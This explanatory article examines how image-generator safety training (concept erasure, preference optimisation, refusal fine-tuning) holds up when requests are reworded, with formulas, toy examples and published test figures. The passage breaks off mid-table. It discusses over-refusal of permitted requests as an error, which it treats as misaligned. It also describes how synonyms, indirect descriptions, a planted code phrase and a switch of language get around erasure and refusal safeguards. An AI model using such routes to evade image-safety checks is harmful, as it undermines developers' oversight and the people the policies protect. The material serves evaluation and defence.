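# How well safety training of image generators generalises when users reframe their requests

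## What is a safety policy for an image generator, and what counts as reframing a request?

An image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures from text, other images or both. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its products generate 4 billion images a week.

A safety policy is a company's written rules for which pictures its image generator may produce, and in which contexts. It covers categories such as violence, hate, sexual content and fraud, and companies train both the generators and the models that guard them to follow the rules. Users reframe a request when they ask for the same picture in other words, in another visual form or for another stated purpose. How well safety training generalises depends on how the system handles requests that look unlike the ones in its training. Only some changes to a request justify a different answer, so a test result means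 little until it is clear which ones do.

### Two kinds of generator

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a picture remains. During training, it receives pictures with noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. A separate network, the text encoder E, turns the user's request x into a list of numbers called the prompt embedding, e = E(x). At each step t, the model takes the half-finished picture z, computes a noise estimate ε(z, t, e), and subtracts part of it. In the basic design, the request influences the picture only through e, so two requests that mean the same but have different embeddings are different inputs to the model. A remark about purpose, such as "for a textbook", likewise has an effect only by changing the embedding.

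The other kind of generator sits inside a multimodal chat model, which handles text and images in one network. OpenAI made this move in March 2025. Its earlier model DALL·E 3 worked by diffusion, but 4o image generation is autoregressive and part of ChatGPT itself, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) (a system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's risks and tests). An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece and predicts each piece from everything before it:

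p(z₁, …, zₙ | h) = p(z₁ | h) · p(z₂ | z₁, h) · … · p(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁, h)

Here the z's are pieces of the picture and h is the conversation so far, including any images the user has uploaded. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* describes training on online images and text jointly, which lets users refine a picture over several turns. A chat model can therefore interpret a stated purpose as the reason for the request. It can also respond in text, with a question about what the picture is for or a refusal. The request is no longer just one sentence, because it includes earlier turns and uploaded photos.

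### What a policy category looks like

According to OpenAI's 2025 card, depicting violence in "artistic, creative or fictional contexts is generally allowed", but OpenAI aims to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent pictures "in certain contexts", which the card does not list. Users may generate hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context if they do not clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas. For example, a user could generate a hateful symbol for a history worksheet but not for an extremist group's recruitment poster.

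Whether an image falls under a policy category depends on its visual form and how it is used, as well as the objects it shows. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, for example, prohibits impersonating a person only when it is done without explicit disclosure and "in order to deceive", and Google reserves the right to make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds.

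Some rules depend on facts that the image itself doesn't show. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) bars users from editing images of real people without their explicit consent. When 4o image generation launched, OpenAI let users generate photorealistic children from a text description, subject to its other rules, but did not let them edit uploaded photographs of children. The rules could therefore allow one picture and prohibit a similar one because they were made differently. Bullying is even harder to identify from an image, and OpenAI acknowledged that sometimes only the intended victim would recognise it.

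Policies also change. OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E models from drawing any public figure, but in March 2025 it began to allow adult public figures, subject to its other rules and an opt-out. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the company's head of model behaviour described this as a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm. The new policy is probably better for users, but it is harder for a model to learn. A model can apply a total ban once it recognises the name or face, whereas a rule that allows satire and forbids abuse also requires it to judge whether the picture is satirical or abusive.

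### Where the policy acts

A deployed system applies its policy at several points, which together form the safety stack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a typical one. (Images 2.6 followed on November 4.)

Before the request reaches the generator, language models check it against the policy, and the system refuses it if they find a violation. Another model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then monitors everything that goes into the generator. It reads both images and text, and OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. The system also analyses uploaded images and instructions together, because an innocent photograph and an innocent-looking instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit. If the monitor finds no violation, the generator makes the picture, and the monitor checks it before the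 user sees it. OpenAI also runs slower, offline checks, and in some cases of repeated misuse it suspends accounts.

The generator's own training is also a layer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode", where the model reasons and uses tools before drawing. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a disallowed request into a safe picture, an outcome between refusing and complying. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, 6.7% of the pictures from thinking mode broke the policy before any check, compared with 22.0% from standard mode.

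Safety checkers, the separate models that judge requests or images, come in two designs. One uses a fixed set of categories. The model in OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* takes text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. The other design is a reasoning monitor, which can work from the policy text. Diffus' *OpenAI's GPT Image 1* reproduces OpenAI's statement from the 4o launch that the company had trained a reasoning model to work directly from human-written safety specifications, and had used the model during development to find ambiguities in its own policies.

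Reframing affects the layers differently because they receive different inputs. A check on the request uses only the user's words and uploads, so rewording can change its result. If the reworded request still produces the same picture, the check on the output may catch it because it examines the picture itself.

OpenAI's published figures for Images 2.0 show how much this second chance helps. In standard mode, 3,112 prompts produced 685 violating pictures. The image check caught 598 of them. The prompt check caught 529, including 60 that the image check had missed, and 27 pictures got past both. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 would have got through. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58. So the two checks share some blind spots, but not many.

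### Four ways to change a request

In this invented example, a company sells greeting cards and lets customers design them with an image generator. Many customers are afraid of spiders, so the company's safety policy has this category: "Spiders. No picture in which a viewer can recognise a spider, in any visual style. Exception: labelled pictures for biology lessons, on accounts registered to a school." A customer asks for "a hairy spider on a pillow", and the system refuses. Four further requests follow.

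| What changes | New request | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| The words, with the same meaning | "A furry eight-legged web-builder, resting on a pillow" | Refuse |
| The visual form | The same spider as a cartoon, as a line diagram, or added to the customer's own photo of a bed | Refuse |
| The stated purpose, with the same picture | "A hairy spider on a pillow, for the cover of my novel" | Refuse |
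| The context, in a way the policy permits | A teacher on a school account asks for a spider with its body parts labelled, for a biology lesson | Draw |

Only the new wording is a simple case. Whether a change of visual form should matter depends on the policy. The system should refuse the cartoon because the company's policy bans spiders "in any visual style". If the policy had said "no photorealistic spiders", the cartoon would be allowed and refusing it would be a mistake. OpenAI makes this kind of distinction in its rule on violence.

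The novelist and the teacher are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because anyone can type "for a biology lesson" as easily as "for my novel". In the example, the system can distinguish them by the registered account, which it can verify. Real policies often don't specify anything the system can verify. OpenAI's rule on hateful symbols refers to an educational context without defining what establishes one, so the system has to infer it from the request and the conversation.

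The same problem arises with text requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. That person may be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI calls such questions dual-use.

Whoever writes the policy must therefore decide whether a bare statement of purpose counts as context. If the policy doesn't specify this, careful readers can disagree, and benchmarks can score the same picture differently. A tester who marks every "for teaching" picture as a failure will penalise some models for following the rules, but marking them all as successes will reward models that accept any stated purpose.

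### Two properties of good alignment

Let D(x, c, P) be the system's decision on request x in context c under policy P. Let m(x) be what the requested picture shows, in the respects that the policy mentions. Style is not one of those respects in the spider policy, so the photograph and the cartoon have the same m. The first property is that the decision stays the same when the meaning does:

if m(x) = m(x′), then D(x, c, P) = D(x′, c, P)

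For the second property, let V(x, c, P) be the verdict that a careful human reader of the policy would reach. When a new context c′ or a new policy P′ changes that verdict, the decision should change with it:

if V(x, c, P) ≠ V(x, c′, P′), then D(x, c, P) ≠ D(x, c′, P′)

The first formula covers the customer's first three reframings. The words, the style and the novel change neither m nor any context that the policy recognises, so the system should still refuse. The second formula covers the school account, because the careful reader would say no to the teacher's request for a labelled spider if it came from an ordinary account but says yes when it comes from the school account. The second formula also covers changes to the policy itself. If the company deletes the spider category, the system should then draw the hairy spider for a customer who sends the same request as before.

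The second formula refers to the verdict rather than the policy's wording because companies edit their policies without meaning to change any decision. Google simplified and regrouped its rules and added language on exceptions, but stated in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was not changing how it enforced them.

A system can easily have the first property without the second. One that refuses everything is perfectly consistent but useless. A system that complies with any request that mentions a school will serve the teacher, but it will also serve the novelist who has learned to mention one. Even having both properties does not guarantee good behaviour, because a system that drew exactly what the policy forbids and refused everything else would satisfy both formulas. Testers therefore have to compare the system's decisions with the policy itself and count the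 errors.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester sends the greeting-card system 100 requests that the policy forbids. The system refuses or blocks 80, answers 12 with a harmless picture, such as a pillow without a spider, and answers 8 with a picture of a spider. The unsafe rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of test requests that end in a policy-violating image, here 8%. The refusal rate is 80%. The two rates do not add up to 100% because the 12 harmless pictures count towards neither.

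The system refuses 15 of the 100 allowed requests, including one for a spider plant (a houseplant). Refusing a request that the policy allows is called over-refusal, and the rate here is 15%. Across all 200 requests, the system refuses 95, or 47.5%, but this overall rate is almost uninformative because it mixes correct refusals with mistaken ones.

Now the tester rewords the 100 forbidden requests, and the system returns 25 spiders. The unsafe rate has risen from 8% to 25% with no change in meaning, so the system fails the first property. Equal rates would not prove success, because the system could return 8 spiders in each round for entirely different requests. The outcome would then have changed for 16 requests. The better test compares each request with its own rewording.

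Published figures also depend on what the tester divides by. In the Images 2.0 tests, OpenAI's checks missed 3.9% of the violating pictures in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. But thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures, so the violations that the checks missed made up a similar share of all pictures generated, at 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. The unsafe rate and the roughly 1% that OpenAI reports for Images 2.5 are also shares of all pictures generated. A model usually does the grading, and OpenAI notes that such automated labels may contain errors.

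The choice of test requests matters just as much. For 4o image generation, OpenAI tracked "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse", which are 100% minus the unsafe rate and 100% minus the over-refusal rate. On conversations that human testers had written to get past the safeguards, adding the chat model's own refusals to the other layers cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect real-world use, the same extra layer changed both rates only slightly, with unsafe results falling from 7.1% to 6.8% and over-refusal rising from 0.4% to 0.7%.

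## How is an image generator trained to follow a safety policy?

Training is the only layer of a safety stack that changes what the generator itself will draw. The other layers check requests and pictures, and anyone who downloads an open model can switch those checks off. There are three main kinds of safety fine-tuning. Concept erasure changes a diffusion model so that it no longer draws a named concept. Preference optimisation uses pairs of pictures, one harmful and one safe, and makes the model more likely to produce the safe one. Refusal fine-tuning teaches chat models that can also generate images to refuse some requests in text. The training experiments below all used open models, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion, because outside researchers can change their weights.

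### Concept erasure

A developer could remove the unwanted pictures from the original training data, but that means training the model again from the start. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 hours of GPU time for Stable Diffusion 2.0. On 4,703 test prompts, the filtered model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. The paper's own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains a finished model for 1,000 more steps, using only the name of the unwanted concept.

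ESD reverses a trick that diffusion models use when they generate pictures. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely:

guided estimate = ε(z, t) + α · [ε(z, t, e) − ε(z, t)], with α > 1

Here e is the prompt embedding, and ε(z, t) is the unconditional estimate, which the model makes without a prompt. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model, marked below with a star, and trains a second copy towards this target when the prompt is the concept's name:

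target = ε\*(z, t) − η · [ε\*(z, t, e) − ε\*(z, t)]

The term in brackets is what the name adds to the noise estimate. The minus sign reverses that addition, and η sets how far the target moves in the opposite direction. In each training step, the second copy partly generates an image from the name, and the frozen copy makes its two noise estimates for that partial image. Training then adjusts the second copy's weights to reduce the squared difference between its own estimate and the target.

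This example follows one of the thousands of numbers in a real estimate. Suppose the frozen copy estimates 0.30 without a prompt and 0.50 for "spider". The word adds 0.20, so with η = 1 the target is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The second copy starts out identical to the frozen one, and training moves its estimate for "spider" from 0.50 towards 0.10. Suppose it reaches 0.10 and its estimate without a prompt stays at 0.30. When a user asks for a spider with α = 7.5, the original model would have used 0.30 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.80. The new one uses 0.30 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −1.20, so the word "spider" now steers the picture away from spiders.

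The effect also depends on which weights the training changes. Text enters the image network through its cross-attention layers, which link words to regions of the picture. The variant ESD-x changes only these layers and mostly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits removing one artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and can suppress a concept that the prompt doesn't mention. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u with the word "nudity", the number of pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134.

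That is a reduction of 83% at η = 1. Raising η to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, but a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures fell by 34%, compared with 7% at η = 1. Some concepts were also harder to erase. After the team tried to erase "church", the classifier still recognised 54.2% of the church pictures, down from 73.8%, because the training had sometimes removed the crosses and left the buildings. The training data contain the concept's name but don't specify which visual features matter, so the result depends on what the original model associates with that name.

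### Editing the weights directly

ESD still needs training steps. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) replaced them with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, changes the matrices in the cross-attention layers that multiply the prompt's embeddings. The developer supplies a list E of concepts to erase, each with a replacement, and a list P of concepts to preserve. "Nudity" might get the empty prompt as its replacement, and an artist's name might get "art". UCE then finds the matrix W that minimises

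Σ over E of ‖W·c − W_old·c\*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W·c − W_old·c‖²

where c is the embedding of a listed concept and c\* is the embedding of its replacement. The first sum makes the erased concept produce the same signal as its replacement. The second keeps the signals of the preserved concepts where they were. Since W appears only inside squares, linear algebra gives the exact minimum in one go, which is why people call this a closed-form edit.

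A simple example with single numbers shows how the two sums conflict. Let W_old = 1. The concept to erase has embedding 2, its replacement has 0.5, and one preserved concept has 1. The expression (2W − 0.5)² + (W − 1)² is smallest at W = 0.4. The erased concept now gives 0.8, where it used to give 2 and should give 0.5. The preserved concept has dropped from 1 to 0.4. A real matrix can satisfy both lists much more closely, but only up to a point. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase artists from a list of 1,000 and preserve the rest, picture quality held up to about 100 erasures. At 500 it was much worse, and the standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, rose from 14.5 in the original model to 72.4.

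The toy example also shows a gap in the erasure. An input of 5 gives 0.4 × 5 = 2, the same signal that the erased concept used to give. The concept is still in the model, and a different input can still produce it. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, proposed a method called RECE to fix this. After a UCE edit, RECE calculates the embedding that comes closest to restoring the old signal, adds it to the erase list and edits the matrices again. For nudity it does this three times. An extra term keeps the calculated embedding small, because erasing it without this limit badly damaged unrelated pictures. The whole procedure takes three seconds.

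On the same 4,703 prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 186 after UCE, 121 after ESD and 66 after RECE. (These are counts of body parts, so they don't match the counts of pictures above.) RECE works from a longer list than UCE, but the additions are calculated numbers that need not correspond to any phrase a person would type.

According to *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025), most erasure methods map a named concept to a fixed, generic target. Bui, Vu and colleagues tried seven targets for each of five concepts and found that the choice matters a good deal. A synonym, such as "waste collection vehicle" for "garbage truck", did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the least. A closely related concept worked best. For example, mapping one breed of spaniel to another removed the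 first breed and spared most other concepts. When the target was an empty prompt, erasing the English springer (a spaniel) also damaged related dog breeds but barely affected most of the vehicles, buildings and instruments tested.

That locality helps preserve the rest of the model, but it can be a drawback for a safety policy, which covers everything that looks like the forbidden thing, whatever its name. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts and found cases in which the erased concept returned when a prompt described it without naming it. After one method had removed "Van Gogh style", the prompt "A painting of starry night" brought the style back. *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticises ESD for treating one target concept without regard to related ones, and some later methods add synonyms to the list.

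ESD, UCE and RECE date from 2023 and 2024 and were built for the older Stable Diffusion network. Researchers now mainly use them as baselines, as *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) does with all three. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) argue that methods like ESD need too much compute to run on today's large generators, and that closed-form edits distort the model when applied one after another.

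BLOCK removes a concept from generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Infinity by replacing a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network. The replacement is a small network that imitates the layer but splits its signal into separate features. BLOCK then disables the features that respond to the concept's words. On Flux, it beat earlier methods by up to 21 percentage points at removing artistic styles. The main tests covered styles and objects, which are easier to name than hate or fraud.

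Other successors target flow-matching models, which predict the direction from noise to picture instead of predicting the noise. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) frames erasure in these models as maximising a reward, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) removes several concepts by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. These methods differ a lot from ESD, but the developer still starts by naming the concepts to erase.

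### Preference optimisation

Preference optimisation, which trains an image generator on pictures, came from language models. Developers used to collect pairs of answers, train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the reinforcement learning stage is unstable and expensive, and the model can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs.

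For text, DPO compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two answers. A diffusion model can't readily calculate the probability of a finished picture. As *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, Diffusion-DPO uses the denoising error as a substitute. It adds noise to a picture x and measures how badly the model estimates that noise, given the prompt. Call this error ℓ(x). A small error means that the picture is the kind of thing the model would draw for that prompt. With x⁺ for the preferred picture and x⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

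Δ = [ℓ(x⁺) − ℓ_ref(x⁺)] − [ℓ(x⁻) − ℓ_ref(x⁻)]

loss = −log σ(−βΔ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The subscript "ref" marks a frozen copy of the starting model. The first bracket is the change in error on the preferred picture since training began, and the second is the change on the rejected picture. Training tries to make Δ negative, which happens when the model gets relatively better at the preferred picture. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, so that a pair which the model already separates well has little further influence. The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds. (The full formula also contains weights for the number of steps and the noise level, which β absorbs here.)

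Suppose both errors start at 0.20 and β is 10. At first Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the error has fallen to 0.15 on the safe picture and risen to 0.30 on the harmful one. Then Δ = −0.05 − 0.10 = −0.15, and the loss falls to 0.20.

However, errors of 0.25 and 0.40 give the same Δ, and so the same loss, even though the model has also become worse at drawing the safe picture. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this can happen in practice with standard Diffusion-DPO. It corrected the problem by shrinking the part of each update that comes from the rejected picture whenever that part would make the model worse at drawing the preferred one.

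*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), originally named SafetyDPO, applied Diffusion-DPO to safety. A language model first generated 723 keywords for harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. For each example, a language model wrote a harmful prompt around a keyword, then rewrote it to remove the harmful element while changing as little else as possible. The image generator then generated an image from each prompt. This produced 23,690 pairs, of which 15,690 were used for training.

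The loss has two parts. The first applies the DPO formula to the harmful prompt, with the safe picture as the preferred result. On its own, this teaches the model to ignore what users ask for. The second part therefore applies the formula to the safe prompt, again with the safe picture preferred, so that the model is also trained to follow instructions.

A single round of training on all seven categories worked less well than Liu and colleagues had hoped. They suspected that the task required too much context, since a knife is harmless in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. So they trained a separate "expert" for each category, a small set of extra weights added to the generator's own. To merge the seven experts, they ran 100 harmful prompts through each one and recorded how strongly every neuron responded. For each position in the network, they kept the neuron from the expert whose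 neuron there most often responded most strongly.

The merged model's unsafe rate, as judged by two image classifiers, was between 4% and 9% in every category. With a single set of extra weights trained on all the categories, the rate was between 16% and 22%. Categories can also interfere without any training. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that steers each picture away from a list of harmful keywords during generation. The share of harmful pictures from sexual prompts rose from 3.2% with only the sexual keywords to 48.8% with the keywords for all seven categories, because the steering directions partly cancelled out.

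Across all categories, AlignGuard cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's unsafe rate on its own test prompts from 51% to 7%. Two erasure methods, ESD and UCE, reached 22% and 33%, but the comparison somewhat favours AlignGuard because they received only the seven category names. They had failed when Liu and colleagues gave them all 723 concepts. On 4,703 prompts written by people, AlignGuard cut the rate from 36% to 11%. This result is more informative because neither the prompts nor their format came from the training set.

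The choice of preferred picture matters a lot. On AlignGuard's test prompts, the unsafe rate was 21% when the preferred response to a harmful prompt was a black image, 16% when it was the harmful picture with a warning sign over it, and 7% when it was the matching safe picture. A safe picture that differs from the harmful one in just one respect probably helps the model learn more precisely what to avoid.

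The labels are rough, however. No person judged the pairs, and a picture counted as harmful because it came from a harmful prompt. The classifiers flagged only about half of the pictures that the original model generated from harmful test prompts. If the training pairs are similar, many of the rejected pictures may have shown nothing obviously harmful. The pairs also contain no exceptions for context, such as OpenAI's allowance for a hateful symbol on a history worksheet, because AlignGuard's data always labels the harmless version as preferred.

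Diffusion-DPO and AlignGuard are also older methods, from before 2025. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) criticise such methods for learning from a fixed set of examples, regardless of what the model currently draws. They instead use online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on pictures it generates during training.

### Refusal fine-tuning

The training data for refusals in text are conversations. Some pair a forbidden request with a written refusal, and others pair a harmless request with a "yes" and a picture. Without the harmless ones, the model could reduce its loss by refusing everything. Training then raises the probability of the desired reply r, piece by piece, given the conversation h:

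loss = −[log p(r₁ | h) + log p(r₂ | r₁, h) + …]

An autoregressive model refuses or accepts a request through the same chain of predictions that it uses to draw. At the start of its reply, it either begins a sentence of refusal or agrees and goes on to produce the picture.

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested safety training on Janus-Pro, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used pictures of feet as a stand-in for a harmful category. They trained the model to refuse requests for feet, including deliberately misspelled ones, and to accept a set of harmless requests. The training changed only the language part of the model. Afterwards, the model refused 89% of requests that mentioned feet and accepted every harmless request.

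Before the refusal training, the team had also taught the model that the very rare phrase "secondary balance units" meant feet. The refusal examples did not include this phrase, and the model refused only 24% of requests that used it. Refusal rates varied a lot between the three training runs, but the rare phrase lowered them in every run. Because the researchers taught the model this phrase themselves, the experiment shows that such a gap can exist, but not how common it is in released models.

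A further test showed that the refusal training had changed what the model wrote in response to certain words but left its ability to draw intact. In Janus-Pro's standard drawing mode, the software inserts the marker that opens a picture, so the model skips the written reply. The refusal-trained models still drew recognisable feet in this mode. Concept erasure instead aims to produce a model that accepts the request but can no longer fulfil it.

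In the same study, ChatGPT-5 got about 6% of the details that the researchers checked wrong when it drew famous film posters from memory, but 45% wrong when it described the same posters in words. This suggests that drawing and describing are somewhat separate abilities in a model, so a refusal that depends on words may not use everything the model has learned about the picture.

In a commercial product, a refusal may also come from the system around the model, and *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates these refusals from the model's own. In its tests, 26.4% of text-to-image requests to GPT-5 ended in unsafe output, compared with 6.2% of text-only requests. Part of the gap may exist because the image and text requests covered different sets of harms. Still, nearly all of the 15 models examined did worse when the output was an image, which would make sense if most refusal training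 concerns text.

Developers can also train a model to answer a disallowed request with a safe picture instead of refusing. OpenAI's thinking mode does this with a chat model, and AlignGuard has a similar goal but uses a diffusion model.

### Examples in place of the policy

None of these methods requires the generator to read the policy. Somebody first converts the policy into examples, and the training uses only those. For the greeting-card company that bans spiders, the conversion might look like this:

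| Method | What the training uses | What happens to the exception for schools |
|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | The names "spider" and "tarantula", perhaps with a replacement for each | It disappears, because the same weights serve every account |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of pictures, such as a spider on a pillow and the same pillow without it | It can enter only through the prompt, and any customer can copy a prompt |
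| Refusal fine-tuning | Requests for spiders with refusals, and other requests with a "yes" | It can survive if the model sees the account type and somebody writes examples that use it |

In each case, training looks for the weights θ that minimise a sum over the examples:

Σᵢ loss(θ; exampleᵢ)

The policy P influences only the choice of examples and does not appear in this sum. If the company deletes the spider category, the generator will keep avoiding spiders until somebody prepares new data and retrains it. The generator alone therefore lacks the second property of good alignment, that its decisions change when the policy does. A reasoning monitor that works from the policy text at least receives the new wording.

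Training examples can still generalise well beyond what they show. ESD removed most nudity by training on one word, even for prompts that never mentioned nudity, and AlignGuard's training on machine-written prompts helped with prompts written by people. But many rules can fit the same examples. If every forbidden spider in the company's data is a photograph, then "avoid spiders" and "avoid photographs of spiders" produce the same loss. The policy makes clear that the first rule is intended by including the phrase "in any visual style", but that phrase is not in the training data.

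## Why can safety training fail when the meaning stays and the wording changes?

Aerni and colleagues trained versions of Janus-Pro to refuse requests for pictures of feet. These models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24% of those that used "secondary balance units", a rare phrase for feet that the team had taught them beforehand. The phrase has fewer than ten Google results. The team taught it with 50 photographs of feet, mixing in 32 unrelated pictures for each one to preserve the model's other abilities. The refusal training then used 110 requests for feet and 110 harmless ones.

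The team ran this procedure three times with different random seeds. It then sent each finished model four requests, 512 times each: a foot, a pair of feet, a secondary balance unit and a pair of secondary balance units. Two of the three models never refused the rare phrase. The average refusal rate was 24%, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time.

All three models refused the ordinary word most of the time, so a trainer who tested only that word would have thought that all three worked. Although the models were trained with the same procedure, the refusal mostly carried over to the new phrase in one and not at all in the other two. Aerni and colleagues compare the phrase to the code words that some online forums use. They point out that a trainer who doesn't know such an expression can't test for it, and that whether a particular model refuses it depends on chance.

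### Synonyms and descriptions of erased concepts

Ordinary synonyms make a more realistic test, because the generator learned them from its original training data and no researcher planted them. Most of these tests are of concept erasure. For example, a tester erases "airplane" from the generator, asks for "a photo of a jet", and uses a classifier to check whether the picture shows an airplane.

Synonym tests can overstate how much a model has erased. Bui and colleagues ran the test on a copy of Stable Diffusion with nothing erased. When the prompt used an object's usual name, a classifier's first guess was correct for 78% of the pictures. With synonyms, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck", this fell to 58.5%. The object was among the classifier's top five guesses for 92.5% of the synonym pictures, so most of them probably showed something close to the right object. But a tester who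 looked only at first guesses would wrongly conclude that the model had erased 41.5% of the synonyms.

A failure rate therefore needs the unmodified model as its baseline. The surviving share is the percentage of pictures in which the classifier still finds the concept after erasure, divided by the same percentage for the unmodified model. It is roughly the part of the original ability that remains. After Bui and colleagues applied ESD, the classifier found the erased objects in 4.5% of pictures with the usual name and 8.5% with synonyms. With synonyms, the classifier also found the objects less often in the unmodified model's pictures, so the surviving share rose more steeply than the failure rate, from 6% to 15%.

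The table gives the same calculation for three tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It covers ESD and MACE, a 2024 method that erases concepts by fine-tuning small sets of extra weights in the cross-attention layers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, erased ten kinds of object one at a time and tried three synonyms for each. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, erased 79 kinds of object and also used descriptions that avoid the object's name. One of their long descriptions of a dog begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". They checked that human participants understood the indirect prompts as intended.

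| Test | Prompt | Unmodified model | ESD (surviving share) | MACE (surviving share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Name | 98.6% | 18.3% (19%) | 8.5% (9%) |
| | Synonym | 83.6% | 16.3% (19%) | 10.5% (13%) |
| Bui and colleagues, first guess | Name | 78.0% | 4.5% (6%) | 0.7% (1%) |
| | Synonym | 58.5% | 8.5% (15%) | 1.9% (3%) |
| Wei and colleagues | Name | 94.3% | 10.3% (11%) | 1.4% (1%) |
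| | Synonym | 59.1% | 17.9% (30%) | 9.5% (16%) |
| | Short description | 70.7% | 32.4% (46%) | 23.6% (33%) |
| | Long description | 76.8% | 38.3% (50%) | 29.5% (38%) |

Synonyms alone cause only modest trouble in the first two tests. Chen and colleagues criticise ESD and MACE for generalising poorly to synonyms, but their results hardly support this for ESD, whose surviving share stays the same. The results do show poor generalisation for UCE, the closed-form edit. Its surviving share rose from 14% to 28% on average across the ten objects, and from 5% to 49% for cars.

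Descriptions are a bigger problem. ESD removed about nine tenths of the model's ability to draw the erased objects when prompts named them, but half of that ability remained when prompts used a long description. A developer who tested only the name would have badly overestimated the protection.

Wei and colleagues got worse results for unsafe content, where they erased seven categories, including sexual content, self-harm and hate. MACE's surviving share was 35% when the prompt named the category and 88% when it used a long description. For ESD, the share rose from 37% to 74%. These figures probably exaggerate the failure somewhat, because classifiers of unsafe content sometimes flag harmless pictures, which adds to both s and b and pushes the ratio towards 100%.

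The test is almost useless for celebrities because the unmodified model drew the right person from only 7.5% of the long descriptions. Even an edited model that had erased nothing would score above 90% for erasure.

The gap can also appear in newer generators. In *OPSD-Erase*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) erased "cat" from Z-Image, a flow-matching model, using an adapted version of ESD. The edited model still drew cats for 14% of prompts that followed the training templates and 52% of prompts with new vocabulary and sentence structure. The unmodified model drew a cat every time, so a difference in baseline can't explain the gap. However, all the training prompts were in English, while half of the 200 reworded prompts were in Chinese. The Chinese prompts could account for up to 100 of the 104 cats drawn from reworded prompts. The erasure therefore failed to generalise, but the cause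 may be the change of language more than the rewording.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the three older methods that Zheng and colleagues tested drew cats no more often when the prompts were reworded, and UCE drew them less often (38% against 54%). Rewording often weakens protection, but whether it does depends on the method, the concept and how far the new wording is from the old.

### Does erasure reach only part of a concept?

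One explanation is that safety training changes how the model responds to prompts in a small region of the embedding space and leaves its other responses almost unchanged. A reworded request can keep its meaning but have an embedding outside that region.

Chen and colleagues give this idea a precise form. They collected many prompts that name the same concept, such as Monet's style or an airplane, and wrote the embedding of each prompt as

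e = α·v + o + κ

Here v is a direction that all the prompts share, α is its strength in this prompt, o comes from the other things the prompt mentions, and κ is whatever is left over. When they analysed the embeddings, one direction accounted for far more of the variation than the next. If u is a vector of length 1 along that direction, then

e′ = e − (u·e)·u

is the embedding with the direction removed. Doing this for Van Gogh removed his style from the pictures, whereas removing a different direction left it visible to varying degrees.

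The greeting-card company example shows why this might fail for a paraphrase. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, the shared direction for "spider" is the first number, and the generator draws a spider whenever the two numbers add up to at least 0.8.

| Request | Embedding | Sum before the edit | Sum after the edit | Spider after the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spider" | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | No |
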